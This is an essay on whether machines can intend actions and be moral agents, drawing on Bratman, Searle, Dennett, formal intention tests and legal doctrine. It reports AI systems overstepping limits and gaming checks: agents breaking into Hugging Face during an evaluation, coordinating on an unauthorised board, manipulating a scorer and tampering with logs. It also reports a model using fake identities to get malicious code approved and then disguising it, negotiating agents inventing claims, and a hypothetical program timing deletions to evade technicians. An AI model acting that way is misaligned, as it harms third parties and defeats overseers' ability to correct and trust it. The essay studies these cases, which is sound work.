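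Some philosophers take an intention to be a kind of belief about what one will do, and they have more trouble explaining how the two bombers differ. *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences* (2018) reports their critics' argument that such a theory can't explain this, since both men have deliberated and both believe they will kill the children. The same difficulty would arise for machines. If predicting its own effects were enough for a program to intend them, it would intend more harm merely because its forecasts had improved.

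### The three marks in the hospital

The table applies Bratman's marks to the two versions of the program.

| Mark | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Finding means | Absent: the programmers chose deletion as the only means | Partial: it has learned when deletions last, by trial and error |
| Filtering options | Absent | Absent from the story: nothing stops it from starting a job that would block the night's deletions |
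| Tracking success | Present for free space: it deletes again if space is still short | Present for free space and for whether files stay deleted |

Neither version has all three marks, but version B comes closer. What it tracks bears on whether it intends to evade the technicians. If they moved to a night shift and began restoring files then, version B would eventually switch to deleting at another hour. It therefore responds to whether anyone reverses its deletions, and the hour matters only as a way of avoiding that. This resembles Terror Bomber's interest in whether the school is full.

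The harm to the patient is different, because both versions would have behaved the same way if a good copy of the scan had existed elsewhere. The program did not even foresee the harm, so it was not in Strategic Bomber's position. It would be closer to that position if the programmers gave it a forecast of which deletions would leave no readable copy and it made those deletions anyway. What the programmers and the hospital foresaw counts for more when people decide whom to blame.

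It is also unclear whether version B ever commits to anything in advance. On an afternoon when the disks are nearly full, it might recalculate every minute whether to delete the scan now, and get the answer "no" until dark. Or it might put the scan on a list for deletion that night and leave it there. Staff on the ward would see the same thing either way, but only the program with the list has settled anything beforehand. An engineer could tell the two apart by freeing a little space at five o'clock. The recalculating program might then delete nothing that night, whereas the one with the list would go ahead unless the change was big enough to make it reconsider. On Bratman's account, an intention resists reconsideration in this way.

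### Programs designed to have intentions

Computer scientists have written programs drawing on Bratman's theory. A belief-desire-intention program stores separately its information about the world, the goals it is meant to achieve and the plans it has adopted. It updates its information, evaluates its options, rejects those that conflict with its adopted plans, carries out the next step and checks the result.

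*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out a logic for such agents. In it, an intention is a goal that the agent keeps until it has achieved the goal, finds that it can't, or loses its reason for pursuing it. Cohen and Levesque use this commitment to explain Bratman's three roles and to show how an agent can foresee side effects without intending them all. Strategic Bomber chooses a future in which the children die, because he sees no other in which he destroys the plant. But he isn't committed to their deaths, so if he learned that they were safe, he wouldn't look for another way to kill them.

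In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) gave intentions the same standing as beliefs and desires, so an intention cannot be reduced to any combination of the other two. They distinguished types of agent by how long their attitudes last. One type keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, while another also drops the intention if it believes success is impossible.

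The hospital could buy a storage program of this kind. In the afternoon it would adopt the aim of freeing two terabytes by six in the morning and leave the choice of files until later. It would reject a maintenance job that would lock the archive at three, and it would try other files if the first deletions failed. It would have all three of Bratman's marks because its programmers built them in.

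Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in a system, so they can say that this program has intentions. Sileno and Zurek (2023) are more cautious in *Between Hammer and Terminator*. They call such systems "intentional by design" but point out that exhibiting a mental state does not mean having one.

If the programmers renamed the "intention" store "list 3", the program would still find means, filter options and track success, so the objection that "intention" is only a label they chose is weak. Bratman's talk of rationality raises a better objection. We can criticise a person for intending two things she knows to be incompatible, but if a program schedules two incompatible jobs, it has a bug, and we criticise whoever wrote it. Functionalists would have to explain why a program that detects and repairs its own conflicts doesn't hold itself to a standard, or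 accept that it does.

Another objection is about meaning. Saying that a program rejects plans that conflict with its beliefs assumes that its records are about something. If the entry "archive locked at three" is about the archive only because people read it that way, the program may be sorting marks without planning anything.

This worry also applies to machines without a labelled store of intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) notes that belief-desire-intention frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning. These frameworks therefore suit neither version B's learned timing nor a language model, and the paper instead offers a formal definition of intention based on behaviour.

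### The argument from derived intentionality

The worry about meaning relies on intentionality, the property of being about something. The words in a diary have derived intentionality, because they mean what they do only thanks to the people who write and read them. A state with original intentionality has its meaning without borrowing it from anyone. The argument against artefacts then runs:

1. The states of an artefact mean something only because people give them meaning, so artefacts have only derived intentionality.
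2. An intention requires original intentionality.
3. Therefore no artefact has intentions.

The best-known support for the first premise comes from John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with a rule book for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions and he passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, but he understands no Chinese. Like him, a computer running a program manipulates symbols according to their shapes. Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) opens with a passage in which Searle says that computers have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that whatever meaning they seem to have is in the minds of those who program and use them.

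Critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Critics can reply that a second system would then be running inside the man, and that he would be no more aware of it than he is of his own neurons. The thought experiment doesn't rule this out, although many people find it hard to believe.

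Searle's case for the second premise begins with his distinction between real and "as-if" intentionality. People may say that a lawn is thirsty, but the lawn doesn't want anything. If a doctor writes "clear the archive" on a note, the words do mean something, but the intention is hers, not the note's. Searle would treat the storage program's list of files the same way, because its meaning and any aims it expresses come from people's minds.

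The first premise, as a claim about all artefacts, is stronger than anything Searle defends. He says that a man-made machine obviously could think if its makers duplicated the causes of thought, for instance with an artificial nervous system enough like ours, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. He denies only that running the right program is enough by itself. His arguments therefore show at most that its code alone does not give the storage program intentions.

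### Dennett's reply

People can predict a machine's behaviour from its physics or its design, but with a complicated machine it is often quicker to take what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. This means treating the machine as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to act rationally on them. Someone playing a chess computer does this when she assumes that it wants to win and will see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, with no further inner ingredient required.

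The nurse takes the intentional stance if she reasons that version B wants free space and has found out that files deleted at night stay deleted. She can then predict what it will do if the technicians change their shifts. The stance gains her almost nothing with version A, because she can predict as much from the rule "it deletes the least used files when space is short".

An opponent can object that a useful prediction of a system's behaviour doesn't show what is inside it. Gudmunsen uses the philosopher Thomas Powers's distinction between external intentionality, which a system has if its behaviour can be explained in terms of beliefs and desires, and internal intentionality, which requires an inner state that makes those explanations work. Everyone can agree that Data, the android in *Star Trek*, has the external kind. Gudmunsen argues that moral agents plausibly need internal intentional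 states, if these exist, but that such states are best understood as functional ones, which many artificial systems already have. This argument goes further than Dennett's stance because it is about the machine's internal states, but it still relies on the functionalism that Searle rejects.

Dennett also attacks the idea of original intentionality directly. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a drinks machine that enters a certain state when it receives an American quarter. Its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin of the same size and weight puts it into the same state. The state now means that a Panamanian coin has arrived, but only because people there use the machine to detect such coins. Searle could agree with the argument up to this point.

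Dennett then asks the reader to imagine wanting to survive until the twenty-fifth century in a hibernation capsule. To keep the capsule safe, the reader builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and change its plans for centuries without help. All the robot's aims derive from its maker's wish to survive, however clever the robot becomes. Similarly, according to a familiar account, natural selection produced human bodies because they helped genes to survive. Dennett argues that if the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, then human intentionality is derived too. People plainly have intentions, so derived intentionality must be enough for having intentions.

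Searle's defenders can answer that natural selection has no mind and means nothing by what it does. Human beings therefore don't get their meaning from anyone, as a diary gets its meaning from its writer. Evolution may explain how brains came to have thoughts without being the source of what the thoughts mean. This is a serious reply, but if "original" just means that no mind supplied the meaning, a machine might acquire some original intentionality by blind trial and error. Version B's habit of deleting at night began in roughly that way, although people gave it the target that the habit serves.

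The dispute is therefore mainly about the second premise. Dennett can accept that the storage program's meanings are derived and still conclude that it has intentions, whereas Searle needs an account of original intentionality that includes humans and excludes anything that merely runs a program. Even if Dennett is right, the program might not be a moral agent. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Dennett requires a moral agent to be an intentional system but does not count every intentional system as a moral agent. She compares artificial agents with infants and complex animals, which people also think have intentions but do not regard as moral agents.

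### Language models

Language models also make the first premise harder to defend. Programmers decided what each record in version A would stand for, so they plausibly gave the records their meaning. Nobody did this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. Developers choose the text and the training objective, and the training process sets the numbers. The words a model produces still have the meanings that human speakers gave them, but that doesn't settle whether its internal states mean anything.

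Some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, tie a state's meaning to the function for which selection has preserved it. On this view, training might give a model's states meanings that no programmer assigned, though they might not be the meanings people expect. Training that rewards a model only for predicting text may produce states that are about words, not about scans or patients. If training rewards the model for managing real files, there is better reason to think that some of its states are about files. Searle would reply that in both cases the model is still matching symbols by their shape.

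Some accounts of agency, such as the one that counts bacteria as agents but not the storage program, are based on living systems. One of their conditions, Fourie reports, is that what an agent needs in order to exist sets standards that it can fail to meet. Barandiaran and Almendros apply such an account and conclude that current language models are not agents. Searle's defenders could use such standards to explain where original meaning comes from. An animal that mistakes poison for food may die, so getting things right matters to the animal itself, whereas a wrong word has no such consequence for a language model.

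But if an intention required a living body, companies could not have intentions. Fourie describes a dispute over whether they can. Manuel Velasquez argues that only individual people have intrinsic intentionality, because only they have conscious minds that hold beliefs and purposes, and that groups have only "as if" intentionality. Christian List replies that firms, courts and states really are agents if they represent how things are, have goals and act on both. Someone who accepts List's view of companies can't deny that a machine is an agent just because it has no metabolism or consciousness, though a given machine might still lack beliefs or goals.

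More sophisticated behaviour from language models won't settle the disagreement between Searle and Dennett. When Mythos 5 created fake identities to get malicious code approved, then disguised its earlier activity when challenged, it seemed to look for means to an end and track whether they were working, much as Bratman describes. Dennett would count this as evidence that the model had intentions, while Searle could accept every detail of the incident and still say that it only behaved as if it had them.

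Courts don't always have to settle whether an artefact can have intentions before they rule. Velasquez notes that a legal system can declare that it will treat something as if it had intentions, and Fourie wants to separate legal from moral agency so that courts can consider AI systems without first deciding whether they are moral agents. A court could therefore treat the storage program as if it had intended to avoid the technicians, and still hold the hospital liable for the loss of the scan.

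## How observers attribute intention to machines

Dennett advises taking the intentional stance towards a machine wherever doing so predicts its behaviour well. This leaves open how well the stance has to predict and what an observer should compare it with. Computer scientists have tried to answer these questions with formal tests, while psychologists have asked people to judge a robot's intentions from a story or a video. Courts have longer experience of attributing intentions without examining a mind, since they have done so with companies for over a century.

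### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device explanation links inputs directly to outputs, for example "if the room is too cold, start heating". An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. Either explanation gives a probability to each move the system makes, so an observer can multiply these probabilities and compare the totals using Bayes' rule:

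odds of agency afterwards = odds beforehand × P(moves | agent) ÷ P(moves | device)

Suppose a system makes ten moves. The agent explanation gives each move a probability of 0.8, and the device explanation gives each 0.25, the same as a random guess among four options. Each move is 3.2 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, and all ten together are about 112,600 times as likely. An observer who began at 1,000 to 1 against agency should end at about 113 to 1 in favour.

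Suppose an engineer now thinks of a better device explanation, which gives each move a probability of 0.75. The ten moves become only 1.9 times as likely on the agent explanation, and the odds are about 524 to 1 against agency, even though the system has done nothing different. The system would have to make 108 such moves before the odds favoured agency again.

Orseau and colleagues start by treating a system as equally likely to be an agent or a device. They tested their method on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent explanations, the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. The device explanations were rules that determined each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle, and there are more than 100 trillion such rules. The method averages over all the explanations of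 each type, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, device explanations were favoured over agent explanations by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to a balloon, agent explanations were favoured by about 940 to 1. They were also favoured when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because no simple rule would have got it there. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because a rule about turning explains its movement as well as a supposed desire to avoid walls does.

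Two other results show how much the classification depends on which explanations the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. The method classified it as an agent if the agent explanations allowed a change of goal, and as a device if they did not. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, although neither type of explanation fitted well. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so "probably an agent" only means that the goals considered explain the movement better than the rules considered.

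An engineer who knows version B's code has a rule that predicts every deletion, so the method would lead her to classify the program as a device. The nurse has no such rule and would predict the deletions better by assuming that the program has a goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this result because they define the probability of agency as subjective and dependent on what the observer knows. Floridi and Sanders similarly claim that agency depends on the level of abstraction, but in Orseau and colleagues' method the answer is a matter of degree.

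Whether an observer attributes intention to a machine also depends on how much the observer can compute. The Go-playing program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. But an observer with unlimited computing power could turn any agent explanation into a device explanation by writing the goal and a planning procedure into the device's rule. This would lengthen the rule by a fixed amount, which limits the advantage the agent explanation could ever have. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising explanations that take a long time to compute.

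### Which effects did it intend?

A system may not have intended everything it caused, even if a goal explains what it does. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition is meant to separate intended effects from unintended ones. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

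In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would suit him just as well, so he intended to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway but the money were not guaranteed, he would still want to start the fire. He therefore did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

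People often have several reasons for what they do. Alice gives to charity to help others, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and she would keep the money if she could have only one of these benefits. The definition therefore looks for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, is not in the set. In simplified notation, the condition is:

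E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂ is another policy it could have followed, U is how well things go by the agent's own standards, and E is the expected value. Y is the smallest set of outcomes that makes the inequality true. The full definition restricts the circumstances in which Y is fixed, so that an agent can't intend something that would have happened whatever it did. For example, a video app may gain viewing time because a user falls asleep with it running, but the app's recommendation program did not intend that gain if its choices could not have affected it.

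On this definition, version B intends its deletions to last, because deleting by day would be just as good if the technicians were certain to leave the files deleted. It does not intend to harm the patient, because even if the harm were certain to happen anyway, the program would still delete the scan to free up space.

An observer would have to know what the agent values and believes to apply the definition directly. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a test based on behaviour alone, in which the observer fixes an outcome and checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the system always finds the best policy however its surroundings change, and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

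They apply the test to programs trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, changed course and so passes the test.

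Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model's answer was to call for emergency help and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the answer was to take aspirin, subject to allergies. Ward and colleagues take the change as evidence that the model intended its first answer to make the user get help.

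In another demonstration, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user said the word, and kept hinting if the user said "apple" instead. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked towards "monkey" first. The definition also counts such intermediate steps as intended, because the model could stop working towards a step that was sure to happen anyway.

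In the last demonstration, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive from French, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make" it. Taken at face value, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised this all along, but given more weight to avoiding harm because of the new wording. In either case, the added sentence did more than establish that the user already knew how to make the explosive. The same could be true of the ambulance, since telling a model that help is coming also changes the situation it is advising on. These demonstrations are single exchanges, so they do not show how often the model would respond in the same way.

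A more general problem is that very simple systems pass the test. A thermostat stops heating if something else is certain to warm the room, and version A stops deleting if someone else frees the space. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test covers a very broad range of systems, and consider it more appropriate for systems that are better modelled as rational. An observer might therefore first use Orseau and colleagues' comparison to find out whether a goal explains the behaviour at all, and only then ask which outcomes the system intended.

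### What people say about harmful robots

People usually judge a machine without any such test. In three studies by Swiderska and Küster (2020), reported in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, participants learned about a robot and an elderly man who was falling or about to be knocked down. They then rated the robot's behaviour from 1 ("definitely accidental") to 7 ("definitely intentional"). The effect size in the table is partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings associated with the robot's behaviour after excluding variation due to other factors.

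| Participants | What they read or saw | Average rating of intentionality | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | A story in which a care robot attacks the man or fails to support him | Attack 2.86, failure 2.40 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 112 | A picture in which the robot attacks him with a club, reaches out to help or does nothing | Attack 5.89, help 4.71, nothing 4.92 | 0.10 |
| 129 | An animation in which a robot or a human kicks him or runs to help | Kick 6.30, help 4.52 | 0.21 |

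Readers of the story were reluctant to call even an attack intentional. Describing the robot's internal states as well as its actions made no significant difference. People who saw an attack in a picture or an animation showed little of this reluctance, and those who watched the animations rated a robot's kick about as intentional as a human's.

The participants also rated the attacker's mind. One theory predicts that people see anyone who does harm as highly capable of planning and acting, because harm seems to require someone responsible for it. Another predicts that people see wrongdoers as having less of a mind, as they do when they dehumanise criminals. The results mostly support the second prediction. In the animations, attackers scored lower than helpers for planning and self-control (effect size 0.16), consciousness (0.13) and the capacity to feel (0.06), and this held for both humans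 and robots. The evidence from the pictures is weaker, because the overall effect fell just short of significance and the attacking robot scored slightly higher for feeling than the one that did nothing.

Participants who watched the animations rated an attack as more intentional than help, but credited the attacker with less of a mind. This would be odd if they had inferred the intention from what they thought was going on inside the robot. They may instead have noticed that a kick looks deliberate. They also could not answer on the scale that the robot's behaviour was neither accidental nor intentional, which is presumably the answer Searle would have wanted to give.

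Moral judgement can affect what people call intentional even when no machine is involved. The philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who is told that a profitable plan will also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care and approves the plan. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. But if the plan will help the environment, and he cares just as little, most say that he did not help it intentionally.

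The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so something about the harm must explain the difference. Perhaps people call the harm intentional because they want to blame him. Or perhaps a person who ignores a reason against acting reveals more about himself than one who ignores an extra reason in favour. Bratman's distinction between intending something and doing it intentionally fits either explanation, since the chairman need not have intended the harm. Ward and colleagues' definition treats the two stories alike, because it does not depend on whether an outcome is good or bad for anyone except the agent.

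Swiderska and Küster's robots attacked or helped the man directly, so the studies don't show whether people judge machines' side effects in the same way. If they do, the injured patient's family may say the storage program harmed her intentionally, although nobody would have given it credit if the deletion had happened to save her life. The hospital would need to treat such testimony with care when investigating what the program was doing.

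### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and 700 joined the attack.

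METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The investigators based their account on records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents had found a cheat for the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats and also tried to tamper with logs.

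This sequence is good evidence for METR's interpretation. Stealing the answers and understanding the scorer are both ways to get a high score, so an observer would at first expect much the same behaviour from either motive. The expected behaviour differs once the agents have a cheat, because they then have less use for the answers than for information about what the scorer will accept. The agents went on to work on the scorer. In Orseau and colleagues' terms, an observer can choose between two goals only by looking at moves for which the goals give different predictions. A long record may contain few such moves.

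The comparison can also mislead if the right goal is missing from the list. An observer who considered only "steal the answers" and "damage Hugging Face" would have found that one fitted better, and might have wrongly concluded that it was the motive.

Someone could base an experiment on Ward and colleagues' test by rerunning the evaluation inside a closed copy of the network and giving the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. If the agents left the simulated Hugging Face alone, this would support METR's conclusion. If they broke in anyway, they must have had another reason. As with the explosives, the new information might also affect the agents in other ways, such as by making cheating seem more acceptable.

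If METR is right, Ward and colleagues' definition implies that the agents intended both the knowledge they hoped to gain and the break-in, which was a means to it. It also implies that they did not intend the harm to Hugging Face, because that harm did not help them understand the scorer. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, but the definition leaves it out.

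The written reasoning is not fully reliable evidence, although it seems to answer Anscombe's question "Why?" directly. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so a transcript may not be a true record of what an agent did. Even a genuine transcript may leave out what drove the agent's behaviour. The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI decided which dates counted as part of the incident. The agents' behaviour over several days therefore deserves more weight than any single explanation they wrote down.

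One agent refused to take part after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious. At least one of these systems could therefore classify the attack as wrong and act accordingly. The refusal does not show that the 700 participants had made the same judgement and ignored it.

### Intent without a mind in law

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts could rule on an incident like this without knowing what the agents really intended, because legal intent is a tool for deciding when an agreement binds, who deserves blame and which risks call for stricter duties. In their view, legal intent has never simply described someone's state of mind.

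In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American contract case of 1954, Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without any human reviewing them at the time. The necessary intent comes from the decision to use the software for such deals.

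Criminal law gives more weight to mental states, but even there, juries normally infer intent from conduct. Courts have convicted companies by adding together what several employees knew, or by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's. Gervais and Nay conclude that Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality matters little in law, since nobody thinks a company's intent is original.

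They propose five factors for deciding whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system chose its own means or strategy.
- **Persistence:** whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its design leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** how hard it is to reconstruct why it acted as it did.
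- **Context:** whether it operates where mistakes are dangerous or people are vulnerable.

Gervais and Nay support the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an AI agent had to build a working web server while the environment introduced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. Over fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. They always reached an agreement and regularly made false claims, such as inventing a budget limit, although nobody had told them to.

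These results show that such systems can be flexible about means, which the law often treats as a sign of purpose in people. They show less about how firmly the systems hold to their goals, because the agent building the server had an explicit instruction and no obvious reason to do anything else. The experiments are also worth repeating independently, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, designed and ran them and did the preliminary evaluation with little human steering.

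The last three factors are not evidence of intention in Anscombe's, Davidson's or Bratman's sense. A program does not become more purposeful because its code is harder to understand or because a hospital has installed it on a ward. These factors are reasons to hold someone accountable when requiring proof of a particular person's intention would be too demanding. Gervais and Nay acknowledge this and accept that the same conduct could count as intentional in a claim for damages but not in a criminal trial. Their proposal works best if everyone remembers that "intentional" here is a legal verdict and not a finding about the machine.

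Under these factors, there is a stronger case for attributing legal intent to version B than to version A because B found its own way round the technicians, although both are equally dangerous in a hospital. The purpose of attributing intent to the program would be to make the hospital or its supplier liable for the deletion, as employers are for their employees' acts. Neither could avoid liability by saying that the program had acted on its own. If managers knew that the program adapted to avoid correction and left it running without safeguards, a court might also find them reckless, which requires awareness of a serious risk but no wish to cause harm.

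Fourie asks whether the law might sometimes need to recognize the machine itself. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, then sorts the eight resulting types by how widely people accept them.

| Type of agency | Example | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult making a moral choice | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult signing a contract | Conventional |
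| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people held liable for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A firm with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

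Fourie doubts that any AI system qualifies as a moral agent, but he takes the possibility of legal agency more seriously. Legal agency is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, while legal personhood is the capacity to have rights or duties. A newborn, for example, is a legal person but can't sign a contract. Fourie suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems might one day have legal agency when their behaviour is persistent, autonomous and hard to detect, and when nobody can adequately trace it to a human decision. He would still hold developers and owners responsible.

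Gervais and Nay would not go this far. In their view, existing law can already attribute most such behaviour to whoever chose to delegate the task, even if that person did not foresee it. They compare AI systems with animals, whose keepers have long been liable for the damage they do without a court having to decide what the animal intended. They also worry that making the machine a party would let its owners shift the blame onto it.

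The disagreement is about whether there are harms for which no person or company can properly be held responsible. The harm in the storage program case does not look like one, since the hospital chose to install the program and could have checked its deletions. Making the program a defendant would not help the patient much either. It owns nothing, so any compensation would still have to come from the hospital, the supplier or one of their insurers.

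## Awareness and emotion as conditions for moral agency

The storage program owns nothing, so fining it would be pointless, and blaming it seems pointless too because it cannot feel sorry. Many philosophers conclude that a moral agent must be aware or have emotions. Awareness and emotion are separate requirements, since a being might see colours and shapes without caring about anything.

### Two kinds of awareness

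Semler distinguishes two senses of "consciousness". Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of a burn. Access consciousness is the availability of information to other mental processes, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no felt experience, would have only access consciousness. It would scream and pull its hand off a hot stove without feeling pain. "Sentience" usually means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad.

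Version B of the storage program has very little access to its own states. Its record of the technicians' reversals affects when it deletes files, but it can't use that record for anything else, such as telling a nurse what it is doing. Semler takes access consciousness to be plainly necessary for moral agency but argues that felt experience is not. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, require much more. They hold that a moral agent must be self-consciously aware, embodied and in some sense alive, though they do not insist on ordinary biology.

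### From accountability to felt experience

Himma starts from two capacities that philosophers generally consider sufficient for moral agency. One is free choice, which a person loses if someone drugs him into uncontrollable anger. The other is knowledge of right and wrong. It requires moral concepts, a grasp of basic principles, and the ability to see which facts make a principle relevant and to apply it correctly in clear cases. Neither capacity explicitly involves felt experience, which Himma brings in through accountability:

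1. A moral agent is accountable for what it does.
2. Holding an agent accountable means responding to it with praise, blame, reward or punishment.
3. These responses are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
4. Therefore a moral agent must be conscious.

The claim about pride and shame is the most open to doubt. It is plausible for punishment, since the hospital would not punish the storage program by locking away its server. But people also use blame to identify who did wrong, demand an explanation and warn others. Semler accepts that praise meant to make an agent happy would be out of place if the agent felt nothing, but argues that such an agent could still deserve credit for helping a stranger because helping was right. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, also holds that a machine could be responsible whether or not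 anyone could punish it.

Himma could reply that blame an agent can't feel is only an assessment, like an inspector's report that a bridge is unsafe. This seems right for the storage program, which cannot understand criticism. It is less convincing for a system that could follow the criticism, recognise that it had given too little weight to the patient, and decide differently next time. Such a system would respond to the reasons behind the blame without feeling ashamed, so Himma's argument would depend on whether blame must also be painful for the agent.

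### Torrance's organic view

The philosopher Steve Torrance's "organic view" begins with what people could owe to a machine. As Tollon sets it out, the argument is:

1. Only a moral patient can be a moral agent.
2. Only a sentient being can be a moral patient.
3. Artificial agents are not sentient.
4. Therefore artificial agents are not moral agents.

Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, explains why sentience matters to moral patients. He imagines a robot gardener that shows convincing distress whenever its owner mistreats it. He holds that the robot either is in pain or is not, and that society could mistakenly attribute pain to it or mistakenly deny it. Many experiences feel good or bad, from the mildly irritating hum of a fan to extreme suffering, and so make a being's life go better or worse. A lawnmower running on the wrong fuel "suffers" only in a sense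 that gives nobody a duty towards it.

This is a good reason to think that moral patients must be sentient, but it does not show that moral agents must be moral patients. Tollon rejects that link, arguing that a machine may be able to do wrong even if nobody can wrong it. He also denies that the organic view has ruled out machine patients, because he finds its notion of sentience unclear and hard to test for.

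Most philosophers accept that some moral patients, such as newborns, are not moral agents, but still assume that every moral agent is also a patient. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) consider a possible exception, an unconscious system that identifies moral considerations and weighs them well in a wide range of new situations. It might be a moral agent in a limited sense, yet nobody could wrong it, because it would never experience its interests being frustrated. They do not claim that current AI is like this, and think it lacks even the basic agency of a bacterium.

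Floridi and Sanders dismissed the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient as "utterly unrealistic", arguing that nothing could affect such an agent. But a thing can be affected without being wronged. If an engineer damages the storage program's disks and nothing matters to the program, she has wronged only the hospital. Floridi and Sanders's objection works only on their broad view of patients, which includes data entities. Anyone who ties patiency to felt experience, as Torrance does, needs another reason to think that only beings who can be wronged can do wrong.

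### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that behave exactly as human moral agents do but feel nothing. They give to charity without enjoying it and betray their friends without regret. Véliz argues that these creatures would not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them when performing some tasks.

Véliz's main argument is that an agent must have felt something to understand moral reasons. Suppose someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason it was given. An agent need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour by drawing on other experiences. But an agent that has never felt anything has none to draw on. If this is right, a moral agent must be able to suffer, which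 would also make it a moral patient.

Véliz adds that rules are a poor substitute for understanding. A programmer might tell a machine never to make people cry, but a nurse who vaccinates children sometimes has to. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but not for cases she has not thought of. This is a serious problem for machines that follow fixed rules, but not for moral zombies, which by definition handle new cases as well as people do. The argument against moral zombies therefore has to rest on their lack of feeling alone.

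Semler replies that an agent can know a great deal about pain without feeling it. It can know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It could also explain in its own words why an act was wrong and apply the explanation to a similar case. The philosopher Alison Hills includes both abilities among those she treats as necessary for moral understanding. Semler compares such an agent to a blind person who has the concept of red.

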